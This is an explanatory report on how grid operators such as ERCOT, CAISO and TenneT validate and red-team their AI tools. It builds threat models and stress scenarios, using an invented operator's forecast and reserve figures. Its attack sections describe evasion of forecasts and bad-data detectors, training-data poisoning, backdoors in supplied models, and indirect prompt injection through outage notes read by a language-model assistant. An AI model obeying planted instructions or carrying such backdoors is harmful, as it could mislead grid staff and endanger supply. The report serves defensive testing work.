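# Independent Validation and Adversarial Stress Testing of AI Used by Electricity Grid Operators

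## What grid operators use AI for, and what testing it means

Electricity grid operators keep supply and demand balanced and hold the transmission network within its physical limits. PJM does this for all or part of 13 states in the eastern United States, ERCOT for most of Texas and RTE for France. Many operators now use or are trying out artificial intelligence (AI) to predict demand, estimate the condition of the network, spot dangerous situations and advise the people on shift. Independent validation means someone other than the developer checks whether an AI system is fit for that work. Adversarial stress testing puts the system under hard conditions, including attempts to mislead it.

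### The control room

A grid stores little of the electricity it carries, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. Operators monitor the balance through the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 hertz in Europe. Frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when there is a surplus. If it moves too far from its normal level, automatic protection starts to disconnect customers or power plants. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper on the operator's own use of these techniques, reports that about 1,250 generating units, with more than 142.6 GW of capacity, serve its more than 27 million customers.

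A balanced grid can still be unsafe. Power divides among the lines according to the physics of the network, and when an overloaded line disconnects, the power it carried moves to neighbouring lines. Operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single major component, such as a line, a transformer or a large generator. An operator may have to rearrange generation even when every line is within its rating, because one failure would overload another line. Operators also hold operating reserve, which is generation or demand reduction kept ready to cover forecast errors and sudden losses.

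The energy management system is the software that ties this together. Instruments in substations send it measurements every few seconds. These contain noise and gaps, so a program called the state estimator computes the set of voltages that best fits both the measurements and a model of the network. To check the N-1 rule, a second program removes one component at a time from the estimated grid and recalculates the flows. A third finds the cheapest output for each power plant within the limits. Each program relies on data from the one before, so a bad input can cause errors in later programs. ERCOT traced most pricing anomalies in its real-time market to erroneous inputs to the dispatch program, and its rule-based checks could miss some issues for over six months.

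A hypothetical operator has a peak demand of 20,000 MW and holds 1,500 MW of upward reserve (reserve for a shortage). Its hour-ahead load (demand) forecast is usually within 2%, which is 400 MW at the peak. If demand exceeds the forecast by 400 MW, the operator draws on its reserve and has 1,100 MW left, enough to replace a failed generator of up to that size. If demand exceeds the forecast by 1,500 MW, the operator has no reserve left to cover a generator failure.

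### Four kinds of AI in use or on trial

AI adoption among grid operators is uneven. *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025), produced for EPRI, a research institute that serves electric utilities, describes an industry with good ideas but generally low maturity and adoption. ERCOT describes adoption ranging from minimal use to full integration, citing a September 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations by NERC, which develops reliability standards for the North American grid.

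Forecasting is the most established use. Most of the AI tools that energy companies had piloted or deployed by mid-2025 were for forecasting, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. These tools typically use past demand, weather and the calendar to produce a forecast in megawatts for each coming hour. Staff and dispatch software use the forecasts to decide which plants to start and how much reserve to keep.

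ERCOT uses two more specialised forecasting tools. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, big customers that can change their consumption quickly. Each tool takes in historical and real-time data, corrects for missing values and outliers, and averages the forecasts of several models. A separate neural network produces an additional forecast for some extreme weather. New forecasts for the next two hours, day and week appear every hour on an internal web page, and staff use them to analyse problems in the market.

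Machine learning for state estimation and security screening is at an earlier stage. Tuohy presented two lines of research at EPRI, both of which use synchrophasors, instruments that take precisely time-stamped measurements across the grid. In one, a neural network estimates the state of the whole system from a limited number of these instruments. It is trained on snapshots from the conventional state estimator, so any systematic error in them can carry over to the network. In the other, a network trained on simulated disturbances predicts how close the grid is to losing stability. Operators and engineers would act on the outputs of both networks.

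AI screening appeals to grid operators because it is fast. ERCOT limits the scope of its real-time studies because the full calculation, which finds an economical dispatch that also survives failures, takes so long. The white paper lists a machine-learning shortcut only as a possibility. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, quoted in POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, said that there are billions of plausible scenarios and that operators analyse only a few. A fast screen could cover many more, but if engineers run the full calculation only on the cases it flags, they may never check a dangerous case that it misses.

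Some AI agents go beyond describing the grid and propose changes to it. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe a system at TenneT, a Dutch and German transmission operator, that uses forecasts for the following day to recommend switching actions to relieve overloaded lines. Switching at a substation redirects power by changing which lines connect to each other, and it costs little because the equipment already exists. According to *GridOptions Tool*, optimal control at full scale is beyond the state of the art because the number of possible combinations is enormous and the best arrangement changes with load and generation.

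The TenneT tool is in use, but a person makes the decisions. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* counts it among the first AI-based tools in transmission control rooms and describes them all as assistants that supply context and recommendations. NESO, the system operator for Great Britain, found that 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States had tools for optimising network layout that were partly developed and operational, but it still judged the technology to be at an early stage. Other work remains in the laboratory. The project in *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* uses neural networks to speed up the flow calculations and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score, to select layouts. The project aims to develop a recommender for the control room in the future.

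Some automation already does more than advise. A tool at Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, predicts how much control energy (fast-acting supply that corrects imbalances) the grid will soon need, selects the most economical offers and activates them automatically, while staff keep an overview. PJM's public position is more conservative. Its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." The difference matters for testing because automatic activation skips the step where a person might catch a mistake.

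Language-model assistants are the newest kind. In July 2025, staff at CAISO, the grid operator for most of California, were trying out Genie, a system from the software company OATI that helps them review requests to take equipment out of service. According to Latitude Media, Genie uses the requests and their free-text notes, past outage records and operating procedures. It flags possible discrepancies, finds similar past outages, points to the relevant passages in the procedures and drafts nightly summaries. Operators then decide on the requests. Staff were testing four components one at a time and aimed to integrate the system by December 2025. Testing components separately makes faults easier to locate, but it cannot reveal errors that arise when one component works from another's mistaken output.

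CAISO's first measure of success was the time operators spend on a review. That fits the purpose of the pilot, which OATI describes as finding out how much more nimble and efficient generative AI can make outage management. But review time is a weak measure of safety, because a reviewer who overlooks a conflict between two outages may well finish sooner.

Other assistants are further from daily use. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents eGridGPT, a prototype from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies that combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. Its intended uses include running 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes and interpreting 1,000 alarms an hour. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are evaluating tools for operators in the laboratory's own operations centre. One reason for caution is hallucination,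 which AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* attributes to training a model to predict probable text. Tuohy reported average accuracy of 75% to 90% across power-system topics when EPRI questioned a range of language models. Those scores measure subject knowledge, but an operator also needs to know how an assistant behaves with a live grid and many alarms arriving at once.

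### Verification, validation, stress testing and red-teaming

People in this field use four words for testing, often loosely. Verification checks that a system meets its specification. For the invented operator, the specification might require a forecast every hour with an average error below 2% on last year's data, which a short program can check. Validation checks whether the system is fit for its intended use in its real setting. A forecast can pass verification but fail validation if it arrives after the dispatchers have committed their plants.

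RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which researchers increased the number of grid operators with AI. The performance of the whole grid began to decline because operators without AI struggled to respond to the unexpected actions of those that had it. This effect may not appear on a given real grid, but testing one operator's system in isolation could not detect it if it did.

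Stress testing means running a system under stress scenarios, each a specified combination of grid conditions, equipment failures and manipulation. In red-teaming, a team acts as an adversary and searches for ways to make the system fail. Testers can turn a weakness found by a red team into a stress scenario and rerun it after every software update.

Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, define red-teaming in *AI Red Teaming* as third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems. They treat it as one part of AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and treat that as part of the software testing that engineers have practised for more than four decades. On this account, a red-team exercise cannot replace the other parts. Requiring a third party makes their definition narrower than common usage, in which a company's own staff can form a red team.

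Spring and Bawa argue that the features said to set AI apart all have precedents in ordinary software. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, killed several people in the 1980s because a software flaw let operations run in the wrong order. Braking software in cars has to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. Small changes of input can have drastic effects in conventional programs too. In a 2021 flaw in the NGINX web server, a few altered bytes could give an attacker total control.

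This is a good argument for keeping established test methods, with some adaptation for AI. The analogy with braking systems is weakest for specification. Designers can write down how a car slows on a wet road and test against that. Nobody writes down the rule by which a neural network turns weather data into a power forecast, so testers have to choose which inputs to try and sample its behaviour. They also need records, but one expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Without those records, an operator may know that something went wrong but be unable to reproduce it.

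### Why good average accuracy is weak evidence

The usual score for a forecast is the mean absolute percentage error, which is the size of each hour's error as a percentage of the actual value, averaged over all hours. ERCOT reports 6.62% for its large-flexible-load forecast in a typical week, an average error of 185 MW. Between 4 pm and 7 pm, the figure was 16.01%, or 449 MW. These numbers cover one component of Texas demand over one week, but they show how an average can hide hours in which the forecast is much worse.

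Rarer failures barely change the average error. Suppose the invented operator's forecast misses by 200 MW in every hour of the year except ten, and in those ten it is 2,000 MW too low. The average miss over 8,760 hours rises from 200 MW to about 202 MW, too small a change to notice in an annual report. Yet in each of those ten hours, the operator is 500 MW short even after using all of its reserve.

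Rare weather produces large forecast errors. In January 2026, Winter Storm Fern brought severe cold to much of the United States. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) records demand below the original forecast, partly because of increased cloud cover. PJM also overestimated load, with relatively high forecast errors, as RTO Insider's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reported. Overestimating demand is the safer error because it leaves the operator with spare generating capacity. Federal regulators and NERC still listed better load forecasting among the remaining needs, in a review covered in T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements* (2026). A forecasting record from ordinary days is therefore a poor guide to storms, though these cases don't show that machine learning forecasts storms worse than other methods do.

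Learned models can also be unreliable in conditions unlike those in their training data. ERCOT retrains the models behind its two tools every day on the previous 240 hours of data. This helps them follow a fast-changing grid, but when a cold spell follows ten mild days, the training data contain nothing like it. The additional network for extreme weather is presumably meant for such cases. RAND raises the same concern about AI that makes decisions, which could act erratically in an emergency poorly represented in its training data.

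Past data are an even poorer guide to manipulation. An attacker who can alter a forecast's inputs may be able to choose the hour and direction of the error, whereas the timing of a storm does not depend on how much reserve an operator holds. The error need not be large to cause a shortage. If the invented operator's forecast is 5% too low at the peak, covering the difference uses 1,000 MW of reserve, and the loss of a 600 MW generator in the same hour leaves the operator 100 MW short. Last year's data may contain no such attack, so a score computed from them cannot be used to estimate how far someone who controls one weather feed could shift the forecast. Testers have to measure that by altering the feed on a copy of the system.

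## Turning attack models into test requirements

Before testers can measure how far an attacker who controls a weather feed could shift a forecast, they have to decide what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. Security engineers call these assumptions a threat model. A test result means little without one, because a forecast that withstands small changes to one feed may fail badly when an attacker can change three.

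### The parts of a threat model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The guidance is voluntary and does not recommend how much risk to accept, so grid operators have to set their own limits.

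The taxonomy lists three main attacker goals. An availability attack denies users timely and reliable service, an integrity attack makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker, and a privacy attack leaks restricted information. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means bypassing the limits a developer has placed on a system. A threat model for a grid needs to be more specific than these categories. For example, "make the forecast wrong" is too vague to test, because only a forecast that is too low uses up the operating reserve.

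Attackers also differ in how much they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the model, including its training data and internal design. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about the model, though they may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. In a gray-box attack, they have partial knowledge. They might know the type of model but not its parameters, or have data similar to its training data.

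Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute on similar data, work out an attack on the substitute and use it against the original. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) say in *HKD-ACPA* that most studies of attacks on grid models assume the attacker has full access to the model or can query it repeatedly. Their own simulated attacker misled a detector on two test grids using only local measurements and records of the detector's past outputs.

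The attacker's access is the part of the threat model that depends most on the control room. Vassilev and colleagues list control of the training data, the model, its source code and its inputs in use, as well as the ability to query the model. For a grid operator, these correspond to the historical database, the software suppliers, the sensor and weather feeds, and the screens that display results. If the system is a language-model assistant, the attacker may also have access through the documents it reads. The taxonomy also includes whether an attacker can change the labels, which are the correct answers in the training data. In load forecasting, the label is metered demand, so an attacker who controls a weather feed but no meters can corrupt only the inputs in the training data.

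The last part is the budget, which researchers often express as the number of inputs an attacker may change and the largest change to any one of them. These limits translate easily into a number of feeds and a change in degrees or megawatts. The budget also includes time and queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An attacker would need about six weeks to collect 1,000 outputs from an hour-ahead forecast that updates once an hour, but would not have to wait if they had a good substitute model.

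### Five kinds of attack and what to ask about each

Evasion attacks alter the inputs of a trained model, so they threaten forecasts, learned state estimators and security screens, which all run on live data. A security screen fails when it labels a dangerous grid condition safe. Because a forecast is a number, testers have to decide how many megawatts of error count as a failure, then look for the largest error that the permitted input changes can cause.

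An attack on forecasting would likely lead to incorrect generation schedules and reserve plans, according to a task force of the IEEE Power & Energy Society. Its *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) also lists inputs to electricity price forecasts that an attacker could corrupt, including weather feeds, smart-meter data, control-system measurements and cloud services. Load forecasts use some of the same sources.

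Poisoning attacks alter the training data or the model itself. Some make the model worse in general, while targeted poisoning changes its answers in a few chosen cases. A backdoor stays inactive until a particular pattern appears in the input. Models that retrain often on operating data give an attacker regular opportunities to poison them. ERCOT's two forecasting tools retrain daily, and an altered reading that their data cleaning missed could influence them for ten days. Testers can retrain a copy of a model on data with a known alteration and see how its forecasts change. They need to check the error in individual hours as well as the average.

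In a privacy attack, someone who queries a model may be able to tell from its answers whether a record was in the training data, reconstruct that record or build a working copy of the model. A forecast trained on the consumption of a few large customers could reveal commercial information, and an outage assistant could reveal when important equipment will be out of service. Encrypting the data during training does not prevent this, because the finished model can still leak information. A test should give the tester an ordinary user's access and measure how much they can recover about one customer. It should also measure how closely they can copy the model, because an attacker can use a copy to prepare an evasion attack unobserved.

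Supply-chain attacks reach the operator through software or models that it obtains from others. Vassilev and colleagues warn that growing reliance on pre-trained models makes organisations more vulnerable to hidden functions. The risk applies to language-model assistants from outside vendors and to any forecasting tool that uses third-party code. An operator can check whether the component it received is the one it reviewed. Finding out whether some unknown pattern changes the component's behaviour is much harder. Ordinary test data will probably not contain that pattern, so good accuracy on those data can't rule out a backdoor.

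Someone could hide instructions to the language model in the free-text notes that CAISO's outage assistant reads. The taxonomy calls this indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrive in a document, not from the user. It lists the technique under availability, integrity and privacy, so testing only for wrong answers is too narrow. Testers need to find out whether planted text can change a recommendation, suppress a warning or make the assistant disclose information.

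### What MITRE ATLAS adds

NIST's taxonomy is organised by type of attack. Testers with limited time also want to know which attacks have worked outside a laboratory. ATLAS, a knowledge base run by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, draws on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams. It complements ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks.

Since September 2025, MITRE ATLAS has graded each technique by the evidence for its use. The lowest grade is "feasible", which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) define as having worked in a research or academic setting. The higher grades are "demonstrated" and "realized". *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that sorts techniques by grade. An operator could use the filter to decide what to test first, but it would be a mistake to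 leave out all the "feasible" techniques, because few organisations run AI in grid control rooms and a lack of recorded attacks on it is therefore weak evidence of safety.

ATLAS now has monthly releases. The September 2025 version contained 66 techniques, and the security company Expel counted 101 in *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (last updated August 2026). A threat model from autumn 2025 could therefore lack about a third of the current list. The project has also begun producing playbooks for simulating attacks. The first scenarios cover prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, so they are useful for testing an outage assistant but not a load forecast.

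General catalogues also leave out much of the grid. *Grid-STIX* (Blakely and Karcz, 2025) finds that ATT&CK and STIX, a standard format for sharing threat information, lack coverage of grid equipment and of the links between computer systems and physical ones. The paper does not make this criticism of ATLAS, but ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK and covers AI in every industry. According to NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence*, the laboratory and Cornell Tech are developing a more specific tool, a framework for red-teaming AI that detects and counters attacks on small energy resources such as those in microgrids. For now, an operator has to add the local facts, such as which feeds an outsider could reach and how many megawatts of error would cause a shortage.

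### Why grid measurements are unlike images

Many of the best-known evasion attacks target image classifiers. An attacker can change every pixel slightly without a person noticing. Grid measurements, however, have to agree with one another. Suppose that 300 MW flows into a substation on one line and leaves on two others as 180 MW and 120 MW. If an attacker changes the 180 MW reading to 150 MW, the false reading is noticeable because 30 MW is unaccounted for.

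State estimators use this consistency to find bad data. After computing a best-fit estimate of the grid's condition, the program calculates what each instrument should have read. The difference between the actual and expected readings is the residual, *r* = *z* − *h*(*x̂*), where *z* stands for the measurements and *h*(*x̂*) for the readings expected from the estimated condition *x̂*. The program raises an alarm when *r* is too large.

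A test that leaves out the bad-data alarm can count attacks as successful even though the control room would have caught them. Zografopoulos and colleagues compare the same attack method on an image classifier and on a model that detects false grid measurements. Against the classifier, stronger changes soon succeeded with little visible effect on the picture. Against the grid model, the success rate stayed low as the residual grew, and the residual set off the alarm before the attack worked often enough to be useful.

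Researchers have since designed attacks that get past both the alarm and the learned detector, but the changes that help an attack evade the detector generally weaken its effect on the grid. Testers should therefore record an attack's remaining physical effect as well as how often it goes undetected.

The same problem occurs in computer security. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which methods designed for images produced inputs that could not exist in practice. Sánchez Collado's doctoral dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (2026), argues that changes to grid data must be physically plausible and follow the rules of the communication protocol. It recommends experiments on the messages and signals themselves. Changing only the numbers that a model derives from them can produce a combination that no real message could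 generate.

Physical laws protect some grid AI from false data much better than others. A false power flow reading has to fit the flows around it to escape detection, but no circuit law connects a temperature forecast to the other data in the control room. Comparing weather data with a second source therefore provides most of the protection for load forecasts that rely on it.

### Assuming too much or too little

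The invented operator from the earlier examples shows how much the assumptions matter. Its model averages temperatures from two weather suppliers, and on a hot afternoon each additional degree Celsius adds 100 MW to the load forecast. An automatic check rejects the data if the two suppliers' temperatures differ by more than 3 °C.

Suppose an attacker can reach only one of the two temperature suppliers. If the two temperatures are equal beforehand, the attacker can lower one by 3 °C without setting off the check, which lowers the average by 1.5 °C and the forecast by 150 MW. A tester who ignores the check and lowers both temperatures by 10 °C will report a cut of 1,000 MW, overstating what this attacker can do more than sixfold.

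Now suppose the tester adds random errors, typically about 1 °C, to both temperatures. Independent errors partly cancel, so the average is typically off by about 0.7 °C and the forecast by 70 MW. This is less than half the forecast error the attacker can cause with one feed, because the attacker chooses the direction of the error instead of leaving it to chance.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that passed tests against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. In one study, researchers got past 13 defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Zografopoulos and colleagues add that grids run continuously, which gives attackers plenty of time to study a model and its defences. A test that uses only attacks the developer already knew about therefore gives little evidence of how a defence would perform against someone who has watched the system for months.

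Real attackers may also use cruder methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords), in which the attackers simply cropped, masked or blurred images. Grid operators therefore have a reason to test simple faults, such as a frozen reading, alongside carefully optimised changes.

Testers should examine cross-checks between sources just as closely. If two weather suppliers buy their data from the same third company, one break-in could alter both feeds in the same way, and the check would find no difference. Testers should trace where the data come from before they count the second feed as protection. They also need to include the check in the system under test, since it may be switched off or set too loosely.

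### When explanations help an attacker

Many AI tools show users why they produced an answer. A load forecast, for example, might come with a chart of how many megawatts the temperature, the hour and recent demand each contributed. Such a chart helps staff spot a forecast that rests on a faulty reading, but it also shows an attacker which readings are worth changing.

Sánchez Collado studied this effect in models including network intrusion detectors, power-quality classifiers and industrial vision systems. Across these uses, explanations reduced attackers' uncertainty and helped them choose which inputs to change, poison training data more efficiently and copy models. The experiments used realistic smart-grid testbeds, which makes them more relevant than results on photographs. The study did not attack load-forecasting models, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

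Removing the explanations would have its own drawback. Zografopoulos and colleagues recommend that explanations and measures of trust accompany price forecasts whenever people use the forecasts for decisions that affect security. Both recommendations make sense if operators control who sees the explanations. That may be difficult because, as Sánchez Collado points out, European rules on high-risk AI emphasise transparency, and operators may have to share explanations with outside auditors and contractors.

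An attacker who sees only a model's outputs and explanations is not a true black-box attacker, so testers can run the same test with and without the explanations and compare the results. If the explanations let an attacker cause a much larger error, the operator can restrict access to them or show less detail. Sánchez Collado also tested a defence that spreads a model's reliance more evenly over its inputs, which made intrusion detection considerably more robust with little downside.

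### A threat statement for the hour-ahead forecast

The invented operator can now write its threat model on one page. The entries below are examples, and a real operator would base its entries on its own network and security records.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | The hour-ahead load forecast, which dispatchers use to start plants and set reserve. Its inputs are temperatures from two suppliers, metered demand and the calendar. The model retrains every night on the past ten days of data. |
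| Goal | To make the forecast too low when demand is above 18,000 MW, so that the operator runs short of reserve. A secondary goal is to stop the forecast from arriving. |
| Knowledge | The attacker knows the type of model, has public weather and demand data, and has seen the explanation charts. Testers also run a worst case with full knowledge of the model. |
| Access | The attacker can alter one weather feed, but not the other feed, the demand meters, the model or its code. |
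| Budget | The attacker has ten days and may make any change that passes the 3 °C check. |
| Exclusions | Dishonest staff and compromised software suppliers need separate statements. Prompt injection does not apply, because the model reads no text. |
| Review | The operator reviews the statement every six months and whenever it changes a feed, the model or the check. |

The next step is to decide how large an error the operator can tolerate. For example, an operator with 1,500 MW of reserve might need 900 MW to cover the loss of its largest generator and 400 MW to cover ordinary forecast error. That leaves 200 MW to cover errors caused by manipulation.

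1. For any permitted change to the weather feed, the forecast must be no more than 200 MW below the forecast from unaltered data.
2. The same limit must hold when the altered feed has also supplied training data for the past ten days.
3. If a feed stops or fails the 3 °C check, the system must warn staff and produce a forecast from the other feed within five minutes. On last year's unaltered data, it must give no more than one false warning a week.

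The operator's simple model would fail the first requirement on some days because the check limits the gap between the two temperatures, not the size of the change. If the feed under attack would correctly read 36 °C and the other reads 34 °C, the attacker can lower the first by 5 °C, to 31 °C. This lowers the average by 2.5 °C and the forecast by 250 MW. Tightening the check to 2 °C would reduce the error to 200 MW in this case, but genuine differences between the suppliers' readings would then cause more false warnings. The third requirement limits how far the operator can tighten the check.

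The second requirement covers both routes at once because the same feed supplies the live forecast and the nightly retraining. Errors from the two routes can add up, so a model may pass a separate test of each route but fail a combined test. The separate tests are still worth running because they show whether the weakness lies in the model's response to live data or in its retraining.

A learned model's forecast will not change by a constant 100 MW per degree, so testers have to search many hours and seasons for the permitted temperature change that moves it most. If they find one that moves the forecast by more than 200 MW, the model has failed. If they find none, the reliability of that result depends on how well they searched, because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, widely used machine-learning methods have no security proofs like those of modern cryptography.

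## Building stress scenarios and deciding how many to run

The invented operator's 200 MW limit on manipulation assumes that a forecast error and a generator failure happen in the same hour. A test that alters only the weather data leaves out the generator failure, so testers have to build a full stress scenario that includes both.

### The three layers of a scenario

Each stress scenario has three layers. The operating condition covers the load, the weather and any equipment already out of service. The contingency is a sudden failure, such as the loss of a generator or a line. The manipulation is what the attacker changes, within the limits of the threat model.

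Suppose the forecast is 400 MW too low on a hot afternoon, and then the operator's largest generator, a 900 MW unit, fails. Together these use 1,300 MW of the 1,500 MW reserve. If manipulated weather data raise the forecast error to 800 MW, the reserve can still cover the error alone, but losing the same generator as well leaves the operator 200 MW short.

| Forecast error | Generator lost | Reserve left |
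|---|---|---|
| 400 MW | None | 1,100 MW |
| 400 MW | 900 MW | 200 MW |
| 800 MW | None | 700 MW |
| 800 MW | 900 MW | None (200 MW short) |

A tester who checked generator failures and data manipulation separately would pass this system both times and miss the shortage.

An attacker must also be able to cause the extra 400 MW. In the operator's simple model, this requires an average temperature 4 °C too low. An attacker who controls one feed would have to lower its temperature by 8 °C, which the 3 °C check would catch. But if the two suppliers share a source, an attacker there could lower both temperatures by 4 °C undetected. The operator would then have to add this case to its threat statement, which covers only one altered feed.

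Timing also matters, because if the generator fails two hours later, dispatchers may already have noticed the high demand and started more plants. A scenario should therefore state when each event happens, in enough detail for another team to rerun it.

Manipulation can also change which response is safe. In *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025) simulated two attacks on a small standard test grid. They responded to both by shedding the same load, an emergency measure that disconnects some customers to protect the rest of the grid. This stopped one attack and made the other worse, although the grid started in the same condition both times. Testing the response against only one of the attacks would have been misleading about how well it works.

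### Where the layers come from

Past events are the easiest stress scenarios to justify, because nobody can call them impossible. Testers can replay the demand, temperatures and outages of a real storm. They have to make sure the model's training data excludes that storm, or the test will measure memorization. They should also update the case to reflect today's power plants and large customers.

Planning rules already turn extreme weather into standard cases. FERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Weather* (2023), an order from the US federal energy regulator, required NERC to write a standard based on major past heat and cold events, meteorological projections or both. In an ERCOT presentation, *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*, Kang (2025) says the order addressed a gap in the existing planning standard. Under NERC's *TPL-008-1*, planners in each zone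 agree on one extreme heat event and one extreme cold event and model the grid under both. They also prepare sensitivity cases, changing basic assumptions to see how much the results depend on them.

These cases can also supply part of the contingency layer. A document filed with Quebec's energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie (2025), quotes FERC's view that planners should study simultaneous failures of generators and transmission equipment in extreme heat and cold. Cold weather can disable several power plants in one night, which a test that simulates one failure at a time would miss.

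Planning cases describe the grid at a difficult moment, but testing an AI load forecast also requires the hours of weather and demand leading up to it. Planning assessments can also be infrequent. The proposed standard called for one at least every five years, according to a regulatory filing on omb.report. A model that retrains every night would change more than 1,800 times in five years. Near-term studies may be more useful. Utility Dive's *NERC adopts new standards to boost extreme weather reliability* describes a second standard, BAL-007-1, which requires grid operators to assess possible energy emergencies in the near term.

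Synthetic weather fills gaps in the historical record. A weather model can produce a cold spell that lasts three days longer than any on record, along with the wind and cloud that would accompany it. Subtracting 5 °C from an old temperature record is easier, but it can create a combination of cold, wind and cloud that never occurs. NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 896 Directives* (2024) describes building a shared library of heat and cold events from publicly available modelled data, possibly with historical data added, and consulting climate experts.

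Experts can also suggest conditions that appear in neither the records nor the models. In expert elicitation, testers ask each specialist separately what could go wrong and how likely it is, then compare the answers. Asking separately keeps one confident person from setting everyone's estimate. But experts tend to propose failures they already understand. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that a test built around expected failures may never find the unknown ones.

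Security exercises are a good source of scenarios for the manipulation layer. The largest in North America is GridEx, which NERC's information-sharing centre runs every two years. More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII in November 2025, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). SANS, a security training organisation, describes its scenario as a coordinated attack by a hostile state. Earlier GridEx exercises included ransomware, malware in industrial control systems, compromised suppliers and rifle fire at substations, according to Security Magazine.

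GridEx tests how people and organisations respond to an emergency, so its scenarios contain little detail about the exact inputs to a forecasting model. Testers have to translate the events into those inputs. They might represent a compromised supplier as a weather feed that reads 4 °C low from noon, and rifle fire at a substation as the loss of two transformers and the instruments beside them. Participants in the 2023 exercise did something similar when they adapted the core scenario to their own operations, according to the American Public Power Association.

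The N-1 rule provides a ready-made list of contingencies, but some dangerous sequences are not on it. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (Nazari, 2026) reports simulations of outages spreading through a standard 39-bus test grid (a bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect). The simulations identified critical patterns that screening for one or two simultaneous losses did not reveal. Testing every combination of losses soon becomes impractical. A grid with 329 lines has 329 single-line outages, about 54,000 pairs and nearly 5.9 million sets of three, before testers vary the weather or add an attack.

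### Fixed libraries, random samples and guided search

A fixed library is a set of scenarios that testers rerun after every change to a system. Because the scenarios stay the same, a new failure probably comes from the change. A library of 50 cases is also small enough to run after each night's retraining. Testers cannot use a fixed library to estimate how often the system fails, because its designers chose cases that interested them rather than sampling cases in proportion to how often they occur.

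Testers can estimate a failure rate by assigning probabilities to weather, demand and outages, then drawing scenarios at random from them. This takes many runs when failures are rare. Estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 to within 10% takes around 100,000 runs, according to Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2026) in *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids*. That many runs would produce about 100 failures, and chance typically moves a count of 100 up or down by about 10.

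Guided sampling concentrates on the dangerous part of the range. Almada and colleagues studied brief line faults that normally do no harm but occasionally overload equipment elsewhere, using a reduced model of the western North American grid. Detailed simulation was too slow, so they fitted a simpler model to it. They ran 250 simulated faults, kept the 25 with the most overload, shifted the next batch towards faults like those, and repeated this 20 times. They then estimated the probability of overload from a final set of runs, correcting for the deliberate bias.

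For the rarest event measured, guided sampling gave a probability of 0.27% after 160,000 runs and just under eight hours. Ordinary random sampling gave 0.29% after 300,000 runs and more than 15 hours. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two estimates were not equally precise and random sampling had the lower variance per run for this event. Their agreement is evidence that the sampling works, but it is not evidence of how often the real grid would overload, because both methods used the same simplified model.

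An automated search uses the result of each run to choose the next, with the aim of causing a failure. It can find weaknesses that nobody thought to include in a scenario library and that random sampling would take years to reach.

### Adaptive stress testing

Many failures can happen in a simulation if the conditions are bad enough, but finding one as unlikely as the simultaneous loss of ten power plants is not very useful. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that looks for the most likely path to failure.

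The method treats the surroundings of the system as an opponent. At each time step *t*, a search program chooses a disturbance *x*ₜ, such as a gust of wind or an equipment fault. A probability model says how likely that disturbance is, given the current state of the simulation *s*ₜ. The search tries to make the following product as large as possible, subject to the condition that the simulation ends in failure:

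*p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *s*₂) × …

The search program is trained by reinforcement learning, which requires a score. Each step adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability to the score, so unlikely disturbances lower it more. A run that ends in failure earns a large bonus, while a run that ends safely receives a penalty that grows with the distance from failure. For the invented operator, that distance could be the megawatts of reserve left at the end. Without this measure of distance, the search could not distinguish a near miss from an uneventful day.

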